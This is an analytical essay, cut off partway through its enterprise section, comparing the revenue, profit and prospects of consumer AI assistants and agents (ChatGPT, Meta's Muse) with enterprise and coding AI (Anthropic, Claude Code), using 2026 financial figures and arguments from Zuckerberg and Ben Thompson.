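# Could consumer AI companions and personal assistants be a stronger business than enterprise and coding AI?

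## What is being compared, and how large each business is now

Companies that build large AI models sell them in two main markets. Consumers use them to ask questions, plan trips, run errands or have someone to talk to. Organisations use them to write software, draft documents and answer customers. Of the two largest specialist developers, OpenAI built its business on its consumer chatbot, ChatGPT, and Anthropic built its business on sales to firms and programmers. In 2026 the market for organisations grew faster, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue. Companies and investors disagree about whether this will last. When Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that investors would soon show whether they saw AI as "a consumer story or an enterprise story".

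### The products

Consumer AI means AI products that people use for their own purposes, whether they pay, see adverts or use them free. Enterprise AI means AI products and model access that organisations buy for work. Coding AI means tools that write, test and change software. It is the largest work use so far of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Most coding AI falls under enterprise AI, but a hobbyist who builds a game with a coding agent is a consumer.

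Consumer AI includes products that earn money in different ways. A chat assistant responds when prompted. A personal agent books, buys, sends email or does other tasks for a person across accounts and services, often without a prompt each time. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or role-play; Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples. One app can do all of this, so these terms describe uses more than brands.

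ChatGPT is the biggest assistant. It had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra's investment-research profile *Anthropic*. OpenAI also sells personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a competing agent called Muse. Google's assistant is Gemini, and Google can build it into Search, the Chrome browser and Android phones. Gemini passed 1 billion monthly users in August, a weaker claim than ChatGPT's because a monthly total includes people who open the app only once a month, most of whom a weekly total would miss. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok.

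Claude, Anthropic's model family, is also available as a chat assistant, but Elliott judged it uncompetitive as a consumer platform. Anthropic's best-known product for work is Claude Code, a coding agent that reads a project's files, edits them and runs the tests. OpenAI's equivalent is Codex.

### Revenue, run rate and profit

Suppose a firm runs an AI assistant with 10 million users, some of whom subscribe, and takes in $8 million in July, $10 million in August and $12 million in September. Its revenue for the quarter is $30 million. Its average revenue per user (ARPU) for the quarter is $3, counting users who pay nothing. Its annualised run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, is $144 million based on September's sales. The firm has not yet earned that amount, and will do so only if sales hold at September's level for a year.

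The computing that serves those users costs $18 million, which leaves $12 million, or 40% of revenue (the gross margin). Researchers, offices, marketing and training the next model cost another $20 million, so the firm makes an operating loss of $8 million. If $3 million of that $20 million was paid to staff in shares instead of cash, the firm may also publish an "adjusted" operating loss of $5 million.

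Run rates deserve the most suspicion of these numbers, and revenue over a completed quarter is a safer measure. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October the company gave a figure of about $50 billion, $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before. Its actual third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to $40 billion. Companies also choose which revenue to include. When OpenAI announced $10 billion of annual recurring revenue in June 2025, the total left out licensing income from Microsoft and large one-off deals, according to a report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted at the time.

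### Four meanings of "stronger"

A "stronger" business may mean one with more revenue, more profit, faster growth, or profits that are harder for rivals to compete away. A firm can be very profitable this year and then lose all of that profit to a competitor selling an equally good product at half the price. Habit, long contracts, stored personal data or being the default on a phone can slow that loss.

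The third quarter of 2026 is a fair example of how much the measures can differ. The OpenAI figures below come mainly from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and most of the Anthropic figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
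| Revenue | about $10bn | $16.96bn |
| Growth on the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Growth on a year earlier | almost threefold | about twelvefold |
| Operating result | loss of $10.9bn (adjusted) | loss of $567m |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI on revenue and profit. OpenAI grew slightly faster in the third quarter, but in the second its revenue rose 18% while Anthropic's rose 144%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter. ChatGPT has a far larger consumer audience than Claude.

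The accounts don't measure how durable the profits are. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' spending now with their spending a year earlier, was about 900%, so on average they spend nine times as much. The increase may mostly reflect how much more work people now give to agents, rather than loyalty. Sacra notes that companies often buy from both developers and move work between them as new models come out. It also reports Anthropic's estimate that price reductions cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

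Investors seem to expect more growth from OpenAI than from Anthropic. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion at its listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Those valuations are roughly 25 times revenue for OpenAI and 17 or 18 times for Anthropic, based on the latest run rates of about $50 billion for OpenAI and $80 billion for Anthropic by Sacra's estimate.

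Comparing two companies is also only a rough way to compare two markets. OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss covers the whole firm, including research and the training of models that serve both consumers and businesses, so it does not measure the loss on ChatGPT's private users.

### OpenAI's crossover

OpenAI entered 2026 with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from enterprises. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, had expected the two shares to be equal by the end of the year. On 14 August she told shareholders that enterprise revenue already exceeded consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The company's run rate was then $40 billion, about double the figure a year earlier.

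Accounts of the July figures differ on which revenue grew 20%. The Next Web reports that total revenue rose 20% from the month before and revenue from business customers rose 32%. 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese retelling of CNBC's story about the meeting, gives the 20% as growth in the consumer business alone. The Next Web is probably right, because Friar also gave the numbers at a Goldman Sachs conference, and 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”* reports the 20% from there as growth in the whole company's run rate.

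The difference substantially affects the estimate of consumer growth. If the whole company grew 20% in July, and enterprises supplied 40% to 50% of revenue in June, then consumer revenue must have grown by only 8% to 12%. That is still fast, since a business that grew 10% every month would triple in a year.

OpenAI's enterprise revenue overtook its consumer revenue even as consumer revenue grew. Mills reported that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, while its revenue from businesses more than doubled. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the enterprise business had doubled during the quarter and now brought in more than half of revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) puts the split at about half each and reports more than 100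 million paying users.

Consumers bring in about $5 billion a quarter, half of the $10 billion total. That is roughly $5 for each of a billion weekly users, or $20 a year. Most of it comes from subscribers, since advertising in ChatGPT was only approaching a run rate of $1 billion in August.

Most of OpenAI's revenue growth since mid-2025 came from higher revenue per user and from business sales, and less of it came from new users. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users, and that June it had three million paying business users and $10 billion in recurring revenue. By the autumn of 2026, weekly users had roughly doubled and the revenue run rate had grown about fivefold.

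### Anthropic's revenue and its loss

On 2 November Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The company took in just under $17.0 billion between July and September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous three months and $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

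Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on two things, Rijo reports. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals, and it took $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The computing bill is the bigger concern for anyone betting on enterprise AI. Anthropic seems to have had more demand than it planned for, but it had to rent expensive computing to meet it and has not yet proved that it can serve its customers at a good margin.

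The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of that to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing, which have little to do with whether selling Claude is profitable. Operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue. That spending covers more than running Claude for customers, so the remaining 42% is not a gross margin.

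The published breakdowns don't directly show how much of this revenue comes from consumers, because they sort it by payment method and customer size. Usage charges brought in $26.3 billion, or 79%, over the first nine months, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%. Subscriptions include the seats that companies buy for their staff, so the consumer share is probably well under 21%, even allowing for individuals who pay extra when they exceed their plan's limits. Before the public filing, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put enterprise at roughly 80% of revenue. That figure doesn't measure the same thing as the 79% from usage charges, since companies also buy subscriptions and individuals also pay some usage charges.

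About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the past twelve months supplied 74% of revenue, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. They spent an average of about $230 each over the year, close to the $240 that Claude Pro costs at $20 a month. Many are presumably individuals, but the group must also include small firms and freelance developers. The average is more than ten times what OpenAI earns per weekly ChatGPT user. The comparison is uneven because most ChatGPT users pay nothing, but it gives some idea of how different the two customer bases are.

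### Why the two sets of figures do not line up

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell partly through other companies, but they book those sales differently. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue (gross booking), while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales (net booking).

Suppose a bank buys $100 of model access through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. The developer reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost if it books gross, or $80 of revenue if it books net. If its other costs are $70, it makes $10 either way, but its operating margin is 10% with gross booking and 12.5% with net. Gross booking therefore makes a company look larger and somewhat less profitable for its size, without changing its profit in dollars.

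This difference in accounting probably explains some but not all of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI, so the real lead is likely smaller than $7 billion. The partners' share would have to be about 41% of the revenue Anthropic booked in the third quarter to close the gap, and OpenAI's total would rise if it booked gross as well.

The operating losses are also not directly comparable. OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss excludes stock-based pay, which 金融界 puts at $2.6 billion for the quarter. Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's $567 million loss includes stock-based pay. The adjusted margins in the table are more comparable, although Anthropic's also excludes the donation charges.

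People use the same subscription for work and private life, which is a harder problem because no accounting rule will fix it. A programmer may pay for Claude herself and use it all day on her employer's code. Morningstar points out that both individuals and enterprises pay for Claude Code. A teacher on a personal ChatGPT plan may use it for lesson plans on weekdays and recipes at weekends. If a company sorts its revenue by type of plan, both count as consumers, although work is a large part of the reason they pay. Personal use of a work plan, such as an employee asking the office assistant about a holiday, barely affects revenue, because the employer pays for the seat regardless. Consumer revenue, as companies are likely to count it, is therefore overstated, because it includes some money that people would stop paying if they stopped using AI for their jobs.

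## The case that consumer AI will be the larger business

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, both expect AI agents for private life to become an enormous business. Zuckerberg is spending Meta's money on the idea. Thompson has argued for a decade that on the internet the profits go to whoever wins the consumer. Their reasoning overlaps enough to write out as one argument:

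1. Billions of people already open a few apps every day, and a company that owns those apps can offer them an agent there.
2. Most of life is not work. People also have health, money, homes, hobbies and relationships to look after, and free time to fill.
3. People will use an agent that understands their goals every day, and the better it knows them, the less they will want to leave it.
4. Once people go straight to the agent for what they want, it stands between them and everything they buy.
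5. The cost of computing will fall until a company can give most people an agent free and still make a profit.
6. So an agent can earn more per user than social media does.

Someone could accept all six premises and still expect enterprise AI to be larger, because none of them is about how much firms will spend. In July, Zuckerberg himself claimed only that personal agents would be "an extremely important and massive market". Thompson (2026) goes further in *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation* and calls providing agents "tech's biggest prize".

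### Zuckerberg on why coding came first

On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (29 July 2026), Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein asked whether ordinary people would ever get as much out of AI as programmers do. Shmulik said people in Silicon Valley build agents, then go home and tell their parents they are wrong to use AI as a "glorified search tool". Zuckerberg replied that programmers are technical customers who will work to make an awkward tool useful, while consumers won't put up with "fiddling", so a product for billions of people "needs to just work". Coding is also digital and "closed loop": an agent can write a program, run it, see the error and try again without leaving the computer, which makes it easier to train.

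If he is right, the growth of enterprise AI in 2026 shows which agents became usable first, and it is poor evidence about which market is bigger. That is a reasonable objection to simply extending the 2026 growth rates. His explanation also gives a reason for doubt, because an agent can test whether its code runs but has no comparable test for whether it picked a good holiday or gave sound advice about a friendship. An easier set-up screen won't supply one. Some personal tasks do have a clear result, such as finding a lower price or getting a restaurant table, and that probably helps explain why shopping became the most common use of Muse, Meta's agent.

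Zuckerberg called it "extremely unlikely" that billions of people would not have a personal agent in five years, "or whatever period of time you want". The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent* presented this as a five-year forecast, which is firmer than what he said. Meta had no such agent on sale at the time, and investors had other worries. Free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays for its operations and investments, had fallen 91% to $784 million, and the shares dropped nearly 10% after the results. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, had lost about $88 billion since 2021. Much of that went on virtual reality, which Zuckerberg had expected to be the next great platform.

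Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, argued that the company's distribution, meaning the ways its products reach users, should let it serve AI products to its 3.6 billion users and to millions of businesses "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". A company that sells to programmers could hardly rely on distribution in this way, since firms move coding work between AI developers as new models come out. If Li is right, Meta can succeed with models some way behind the best, and competing in consumer AI would cost less. Meta isn't testing that idea, however, because it is also paying to train frontier models.

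### The August essay

Zuckerberg described the product more fully on 10 August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that everyone will have an agent that works "24/7" on their health, career, finances, home and hobbies, and that most other AI labs are building for companies, governments and other institutions instead. His own agent monitors his sleep and gives him feedback as he trains. It plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends and orders the ingredients.

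He also argued that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the number of valuable things an AI could invent to help with that person's goals. Use of an agent that works in the background can therefore keep growing after people run out of questions to ask a chatbot. But every extra hour of background work costs the provider money, so it only helps the business if somebody pays for it.

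The essay gives little detail on who that would be. Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing. The marketing trade site PPC Land found no mention of advertising, subscriptions, monetisation or profit in the essay's 6,542 words. The essay argues that people will want agents but includes very little about how agents will make money.

The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle objected to the product itself, complaining that Zuckerberg would "delegate things that other people savor" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*). Her objection is moral, but it also bears on the size of the market. People do much of what fills their private lives because they enjoy it, and nobody pays to have that taken away. In the baking example, the agent did the planning and shopping while father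 and daughter did the baking. The hours people spend outside work therefore overstate the demand for an agent that gets things done. That demand comes from chores and from things people would like done but never get round to.

Osmonbekov also raises the issue of trust. Meta is asking for sleep data and access to family life, and in 2018 it acknowledged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Distrust could hold Meta back without harming consumer AI as a whole very much, since people who don't want Meta's agent can use another company's.

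### What Zuckerberg's revenue forecast counts

Muse went on sale in the United States and Canada on 8 September. By 21 October, more than 10 million people had set it up, roughly one in 40 people in the two countries. That day, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg made the revenue case that the essay lacked.

Most people will use Muse free, and businesses will pay Meta a fee on the purchases it helps bring about. People who want the most advanced models or heavier use will subscribe, as will business owners who want extra features and companies that want Muse for work. Users will also be able to let Muse improve the content and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, which could raise Meta's advertising revenue even if they don't pay for the agent.

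Zuckerberg then said that Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its existing apps, and that he expected Muse to reach "an even higher level over time". A little later he clarified that the average he had mentioned was "the Family of Apps revenue for our existing Muse users", using Meta's name for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its other social products. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report with a translation of the call, translates this as the revenue that Muse users generate across all of Meta's apps. A reader could take that to mean that the forecast for Muse also includes Facebook and Instagram revenue, which would make it much easier to meet.

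The English wording points to a different reading. "Several hundreds of dollars" is what the older apps earn from people who now also use Muse, and Zuckerberg forecasts that Muse's own revenue per user will exceed that amount. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reads the forecast the same way, though without the clarification. "Muse will reach an even higher level" could conceivably mean that total revenue from a Muse user will rise once Muse is added, but Zuckerberg's stated reason was "the amount of commerce that we already see", and that commerce runs through Muse.

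People who connect their email and payment details to a six-week-old agent, and let it make purchases that average over $200, are probably worth more to advertisers than the average American. Meta's figure of several hundred dollars may therefore describe an unusually valuable group, and it would be a mistake to multiply it by the billions of people Zuckerberg hopes to reach.

The larger problem is that revenue per user depends on where users live. Meta's Family of Apps had $64.2 billion in revenue in the third quarter and 3.64 billion daily users, which is less than $18 per daily user for the quarter, or about $70 a year. Meta stopped publishing regional figures after 2023, but in that year Facebook took in about $227 per user in the United States and Canada, about five times the worldwide average of $45. Advertisers pay more to reach people who have more to spend, and fees on purchases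 would follow the same pattern.

If Muse reaches a billion people and earns $300 a year from each, its annual revenue would be $300 billion. At the $70 per person that Meta's apps now average worldwide, it would be $70 billion, less than Anthropic's run rate in the autumn of 2026. Both results fit the claim that an agent can match social media, but only the higher one would make consumer AI clearly larger than enterprise and coding AI is today. Even $70 would be more than three times what OpenAI now earns per weekly ChatGPT user.

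Some of Muse's revenue may also replace revenue Meta already has. A shop that pays Meta a fee when Muse sells a pair of shoes may spend less on Instagram adverts for them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that reaching his forecast "will take some time". According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, AI may start adding revenue in 2027, with large-scale business coming later.

### Thompson's aggregation argument

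Zuckerberg's forecast depends on Meta getting a share of what people buy. Thompson's theory of aggregation gives a reason to think it could. Thompson uses "aggregator" for a company that wins users directly and so gains power over the suppliers who want to reach them.

The theory holds that the internet changed what is scarce. Newspapers once had power because few others owned printing presses and delivery vans. The internet made it almost free to deliver an article, a song or a hotel listing to anyone, so suppliers multiplied and the hard part became finding the right one. People went to whichever service made that easiest. Once enough people used it, suppliers had to join on its terms, which made the service more useful and brought in more people. Suppliers then found the service harder to avoid, even as it could more easily replace any one of them. Google gained this power over websites.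 If a website disappears from Google's results, it loses readers but Google loses almost nothing, so Google can sell the best positions on the page.

Suppose a woman wants a weekend by the sea for under $600. Without an agent, she might search on Google, click an advert for Expedia, compare hotels there and book one. Google earns money from the click and Expedia earns a commission. With an agent, she states what she wants and gets one or two suggestions. The two aggregators become suppliers to the agent, which may still consult them. But she never looks at their pages, so Google can't show her an advert and Expedia can't choose which hotels she sees first.

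That is why Thompson calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators". 华尔街见闻's *Muse发布仅三周，但消费级Agent趋势已无比明确*, a short Chinese summary of his view, describes the agent as an aggregator of aggregators, a humanlike character that handles everything a person does online, with astronomical returns for the winner. Thompson held this view three weeks after Muse's launch, though he granted that Muse had many faults. The software developer Reece (2026) quotes him as writing that people have only ever wanted apps as a means of getting something done or being entertained, and that going through an app will seem odd when an agent can deliver the result directly. Reece agrees that the moment is important but worries that it could give Meta more power over the web.

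In late November, Thompson (2026) argued in *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction* that an agent's ability to solve problems and fill the shopping cart matters more than the purchase itself. Someone planning a party for 12 children doesn't start out wanting a particular brand of paper plate. If an agent turns "party on Saturday" into a list of 20 items, it has made most of the buying decisions before any shop can compete. An agent that builds the whole cart influences far more spending than an Instagram advert, which usually promotes one product or brand. This is the best available reason to think that such an agent could earn more per user than social media.

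Thompson's earlier *Defining Aggregators* (2017) suggests one difficulty with the comparison to Google. It lists three features of aggregators: a direct relationship with users, no marginal cost of serving them, and a cost of winning each new user that falls as more suppliers join. An extra Google search costs very little, but an agent may spend minutes reading pages and filling in forms. Zuckerberg described Muse as "very compute-intensive to run", though he expects to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year. Until something like that happens, an agent has an aggregator's power over suppliers but costs more to run, and every new free user adds to the losses.

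Suppliers can also refuse to take part. Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks of its launch. In September, Thompson called the block predictable and thought a deal possible, because Amazon's investments in the physical world give it an advantage that AI doesn't remove, according to *AI*, a page of summaries of his articles. He also wrote that Meta needs Walmart if it is to wait Amazon out. Websites gave in to Google largely because each of them was small and replaceable. Amazon is neither, and a shopping agent is less useful without it. Aggregation works best on scattered suppliers, such as small hotels and independent online shops, so an agent meant to sit "between a person and everything they buy" may lack some of the largest suppliers.

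### Whether people would stay with one agent

The premise that people will find an agent hard to leave has the least evidence. In *Meta's Muse and Moat-less AI*, the investor Kedrosky (2026) notes that Muse entered the top 20 of the US App Store at number four on 9 September and was number one nine days later. It displaced ChatGPT, which had been number one for most of the previous year, while Gemini spent much of the period well below the leaders despite Google's distribution. Kedrosky concludes that people can switch AI apps with almost no difficulty and that the companies have little protection against rivals.

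App Store rankings mostly reflect new downloads, so Muse's rise shows that millions of people were willing to try a second AI app. Many of them presumably kept ChatGPT. Kedrosky's argument is stronger on how quickly a newcomer can enter the market. That speed is a problem for anyone, including Meta, who expects the first successful agent to keep its users.

Supporters of the premise would answer that an agent differs from a chatbot because it builds up knowledge of a person. This is plausible, but it depends on where the knowledge comes from. Muse learns a good deal by connecting to a user's email and calendar, and a rival can connect to the same accounts in a few minutes. The rival would lack the user's past corrections and preferences, such as a dislike of early flights or a habit of buying wide-fitting shoes. Teaching these to a new agent might take months, although the user could ask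 the old agent to write them down.

An aggregator can succeed without locking people in. Google users could always switch to another search engine, but most stayed because Google was good, familiar and often the default. Easy switching affects an aggregator's profit more than its popularity. If four companies offer good agents and people move freely between them, a shop can reach the same customers through whichever agent charges the lowest fee. Consumers and shops would then keep most of the gains, whereas the enormous prize Thompson describes depends on one company winning.

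### What people want when they are not working

Thompson's view of what people want from AI in their free time seems to have changed during 2026. Before Muse came out, he wrote *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, the speech he thought Zuckerberg should give on the summer earnings call. Thompson has Zuckerberg admit that he has talked too much about AI that helps people get things done, because "that's a business story", and say that in their free time people want connection, entertainment and shopping. The imagined Zuckerberg concludes that Meta should leave productivity and subscriptions to OpenAI and Anthropic and use AI to make its feeds more absorbing and its adverts more effective. In the script, AI would make "every pixel monetizable" and give Meta its largest ever increase in advertising space.

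In the script, Meta would test whether this works by renting out part of its computing to other companies on short contracts and taking it back only when it could make more money by using the computing itself. This is a sensible approach, and it would show fairly quickly whether consumer AI earns more from the same chips than business customers will pay for them.

By the end of September Thompson was calling agents the biggest prize in technology and saying that Meta had a chance to own the consumer side. Shopping connects the two positions, since the script lists it among the things people want to do outside work. He also stayed consistent about the enterprise market, calling Meta's move into it "a big mistake". But the script makes free time look much less valuable to an agent. The US government's American Time Use Survey finds that people aged 15 and over average about five hours of leisure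 a day and about three and a half hours of work, counting weekends, students and retired people. Television takes up about half of that leisure, and people watching it don't need much done for them.

Zuckerberg's argument conflates two consumer businesses, entertainment and personal agents. Entertainment takes up many hours of people's time, and advertising already pays for it. AI can improve that business without anyone adopting a personal agent, and much of the gain would appear as ordinary advertising revenue at Meta and Google. Agents take up fewer hours but are more closely tied to purchases. The forecast that Muse will earn more than social media is about agents, so the number of hours people spend on screens does little to support it.

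### Have consumer businesses earned more before?

Thompson and Zuckerberg can both point out that several of the most profitable technology companies of the past 20 years won over ordinary people. The table gives each company's operating profit for its 2025 financial year, so the periods roughly match. Meta's figure comes from its reported revenue of $201.0 billion and costs of $117.7 billion (Meta, 2026). The others are rounded from the companies' own accounts.

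| Business | Main customers or audience | Operating profit, financial year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Services (search, YouTube, Android) | Consumers | about $139bn |
| Apple (whole company) | Consumers | about $133bn |
| Meta (whole company) | Consumers | $83bn |
| Microsoft Productivity and Business Processes (Office, LinkedIn) | Organisations | about $70bn |
| Amazon Web Services | Organisations | about $46bn |
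| Microsoft Intelligent Cloud | Organisations | about $45bn |

The consumer businesses made about $355 billion in profit and the enterprise businesses about $160 billion. The split is imprecise because firms buy iPhones, families subscribe to Office, and Apple doesn't publish a separate operating profit for its devices. Business software profits are also spread over more companies. Including Oracle, SAP and Salesforce would add tens of billions of dollars to the enterprise total, but that wouldn't close the gap, and the consumer total also leaves out some companies. Meta's profit is after a loss of about $19 billion at Reality Labs.

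The record supports the claim that a company can make more from a huge consumer audience than from selling software to firms. It gives less support to the idea that consumers themselves will pay. Apple's customers buy its phones, but businesses buying ads provide most of Google's revenue and almost all of Meta's. Zuckerberg similarly plans for merchants to pay for Muse so that most users don't have to.

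A bigger reason for caution is that the comparison with search and social media assumes costs will fall, so it can't be evidence that they will. Those businesses became so profitable partly because showing one more page to one more person costs almost nothing, and a few cents of advertising was enough to cover it. If an agent's errand costs more than the fee the merchant pays, a company can reach Google's scale and still lose money.

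### Alexa

Amazon has already tried something close to this. It began selling Echo speakers with Alexa, its voice assistant, in 2014, and by 2023 it said customers had bought more than 500 million devices with Alexa. Amazon sold the speakers cheaply and hoped to earn money later, partly from people shopping by voice. Customers mostly played music, set timers and asked about the weather. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that most of those who did hadn't done it again. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices division, which also makes Kindles and other gadgets, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

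People didn't buy much through Alexa, even though it had several of the things that Zuckerberg counts in Muse's favour. It reached a vast number of homes, and many people spoke to it every day. It also had an advantage that Muse lacks. Amazon owned the shop, so it didn't have to persuade merchants to take part, and no rival could block a purchase.

The obvious reply is that Alexa could do very little. The original version matched what someone said to a limited set of commands. It could reorder paper towels, but it couldn't compare ten pushchairs, check an old email to see which car seat the family owned, and buy a pushchair that fit it from the website of a shop it had never dealt with. Early figures for Muse support this reply, since more than a quarter of its users shop with it, compared with 2% for Alexa. The two groups are not closely comparable, because Muse's users signed up in its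 first six weeks for an agent that buys things, while many Alexa owners received the speaker as a gift. Still, the difference is too large to be explained entirely by keen early adopters, and Alexa's weak software is a good explanation for why so few people used it to shop.

But Alexa shows that reach and daily use don't produce revenue by themselves, and that a company can wait years for users to start spending. Waiting would also cost more with an AI agent. Once Amazon had sold a speaker, another timer or weather report cost it very little. An agent's running costs rise with the amount of work people give it, so if Muse were as popular as Alexa and earned as little from its users, the people who used it most would cost the most to serve.

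### Which premises the conclusion needs

Meta's apps reach 3.64 billion people a day, and most waking hours are not working hours. These two premises are facts, but neither is essential to the case for consumer AI as a whole. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users without a social network, so an existing audience matters more to which company wins than to whether consumer AI becomes the larger business. The hours outside work could support a large business, but people can also spend them watching television.

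The claim that people will use agents every day and stay with one of them is still a forecast. About a quarter of the people who have set up Muse use it on any given day, which is a good start for a six-week-old product but far short of a habit shared by billions. The case for consumer AI depends on frequent use. If people switch easily between agents, consumer AI could still be the larger business by revenue, but switching would be a serious problem for profit.

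The premises about spending and computing costs are also forecasts, and the conclusion fails if either is badly wrong. Meta's apps already earn several hundred dollars a year from each American in the group Zuckerberg described. An agent that only answers questions would have to earn more than that from subscriptions and adverts, and ChatGPT earns far less per user. Fees on purchases make the higher figure believable. Computing costs then have to fall below those fees, including for people in poorer countries, who spend less. A tenfold gain in efficiency would bring costs much closer to that level, unless people gave their agents ten times as much to do.

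Even if all of this comes true, enterprise AI could still be the larger business, and Zuckerberg is pursuing both. On the October call he said Meta was building an enterprise platform to serve as much "high-margin" demand for its models as possible, including through a coding product and direct sales of model access. He said it was hard to forecast how fast Muse or the enterprise business would grow, and argued that having several uses for the same computing made it more likely that at least one would do far better than Meta expects.

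## The case that enterprise and coding AI will stay ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn at least twice as much from organisations as from consumers. The case that this will last is about how firms decide what to pay, and what they do when a tool fails. Different analysts and AI companies make different parts of it:

1. Firms will pay for AI in proportion to the labour it saves them, and labour is expensive.
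2. A computer can check automatically whether code works, so agents become reliable at coding first.
3. A firm's spending grows with the amount of work it gives to agents, even if it hires nobody.
4. Firms spend time and money on making awkward tools work, while consumers give up on them.
5. So AI companies will keep earning more from organisations than from consumers.

All of this concerns revenue. The case is weaker on how much of that revenue AI companies will keep as profit, which depends on competition.

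### What a developer's time is worth

Suppose a software developer earns $150,000 a year and costs her employer $200,000 with taxes, benefits and equipment. If AI saves 10% of her time, that is worth $20,000 a year, or about $1,670 a month. Her employer won't pay an AI company all of that, but if it pays 30%, the company gets $500 a month from one developer, as much as from 25 people with $20 monthly subscriptions. OpenAI makes roughly $20 a year per weekly ChatGPT user, so it would need about 300 of them to match her.

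A 10% saving is plausible. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms, who typically reported saving 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used the company's tools, or 8% to 12% of an eight-hour day. But OpenAI sells those tools, and people are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. In a trial in early 2025 by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. Field experiments with several thousand developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company are better evidence. Developers given GitHub Copilot, which then mostly suggested the next few lines of code, completed about 26% more tasks.

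Consumers can save time too, but they can't easily turn it into money. A father who saves an hour a week on meal planning may enjoy the extra time, but it doesn't help him pay for the subscription. A firm can use saved hours to sell more or hire fewer people, though it gains nothing if ten developers each finish 10% sooner and spend the extra time in longer meetings.

Enterprise AI may have to spread well beyond programmers to stay ahead of a very successful consumer agent. The world has perhaps 30 million professional programmers, and at $6,000 each, they would bring in $180 billion a year. But most earn far less than $150,000. If the average programmer costs a third as much as the one in the example, and AI spending falls in proportion, the total drops to $60 billion. That is slightly less than Muse would earn from a billion people at the worldwide average revenue per person for Meta's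 apps.

### Why code is easier than other work

Programmers write tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. A test for billing software might check that an invoice issued on 31 January with one month to pay is due on 28 February, and fail if an agent's code gives 3 March.

Automated tests help coding agents both in training and in use. In training, an AI company can give a model huge numbers of programming problems, run its answers and reinforce whatever passes, without paying people to grade each attempt. When a customer uses the agent, it can run tests to catch many of its own mistakes before anyone sees them. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a study of its business customers, gives a similar explanation for why software moved first, and adds that other office work has moved more slowly because many tasks come with little context,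 are hard to specify and have no clear standard for a correct result.

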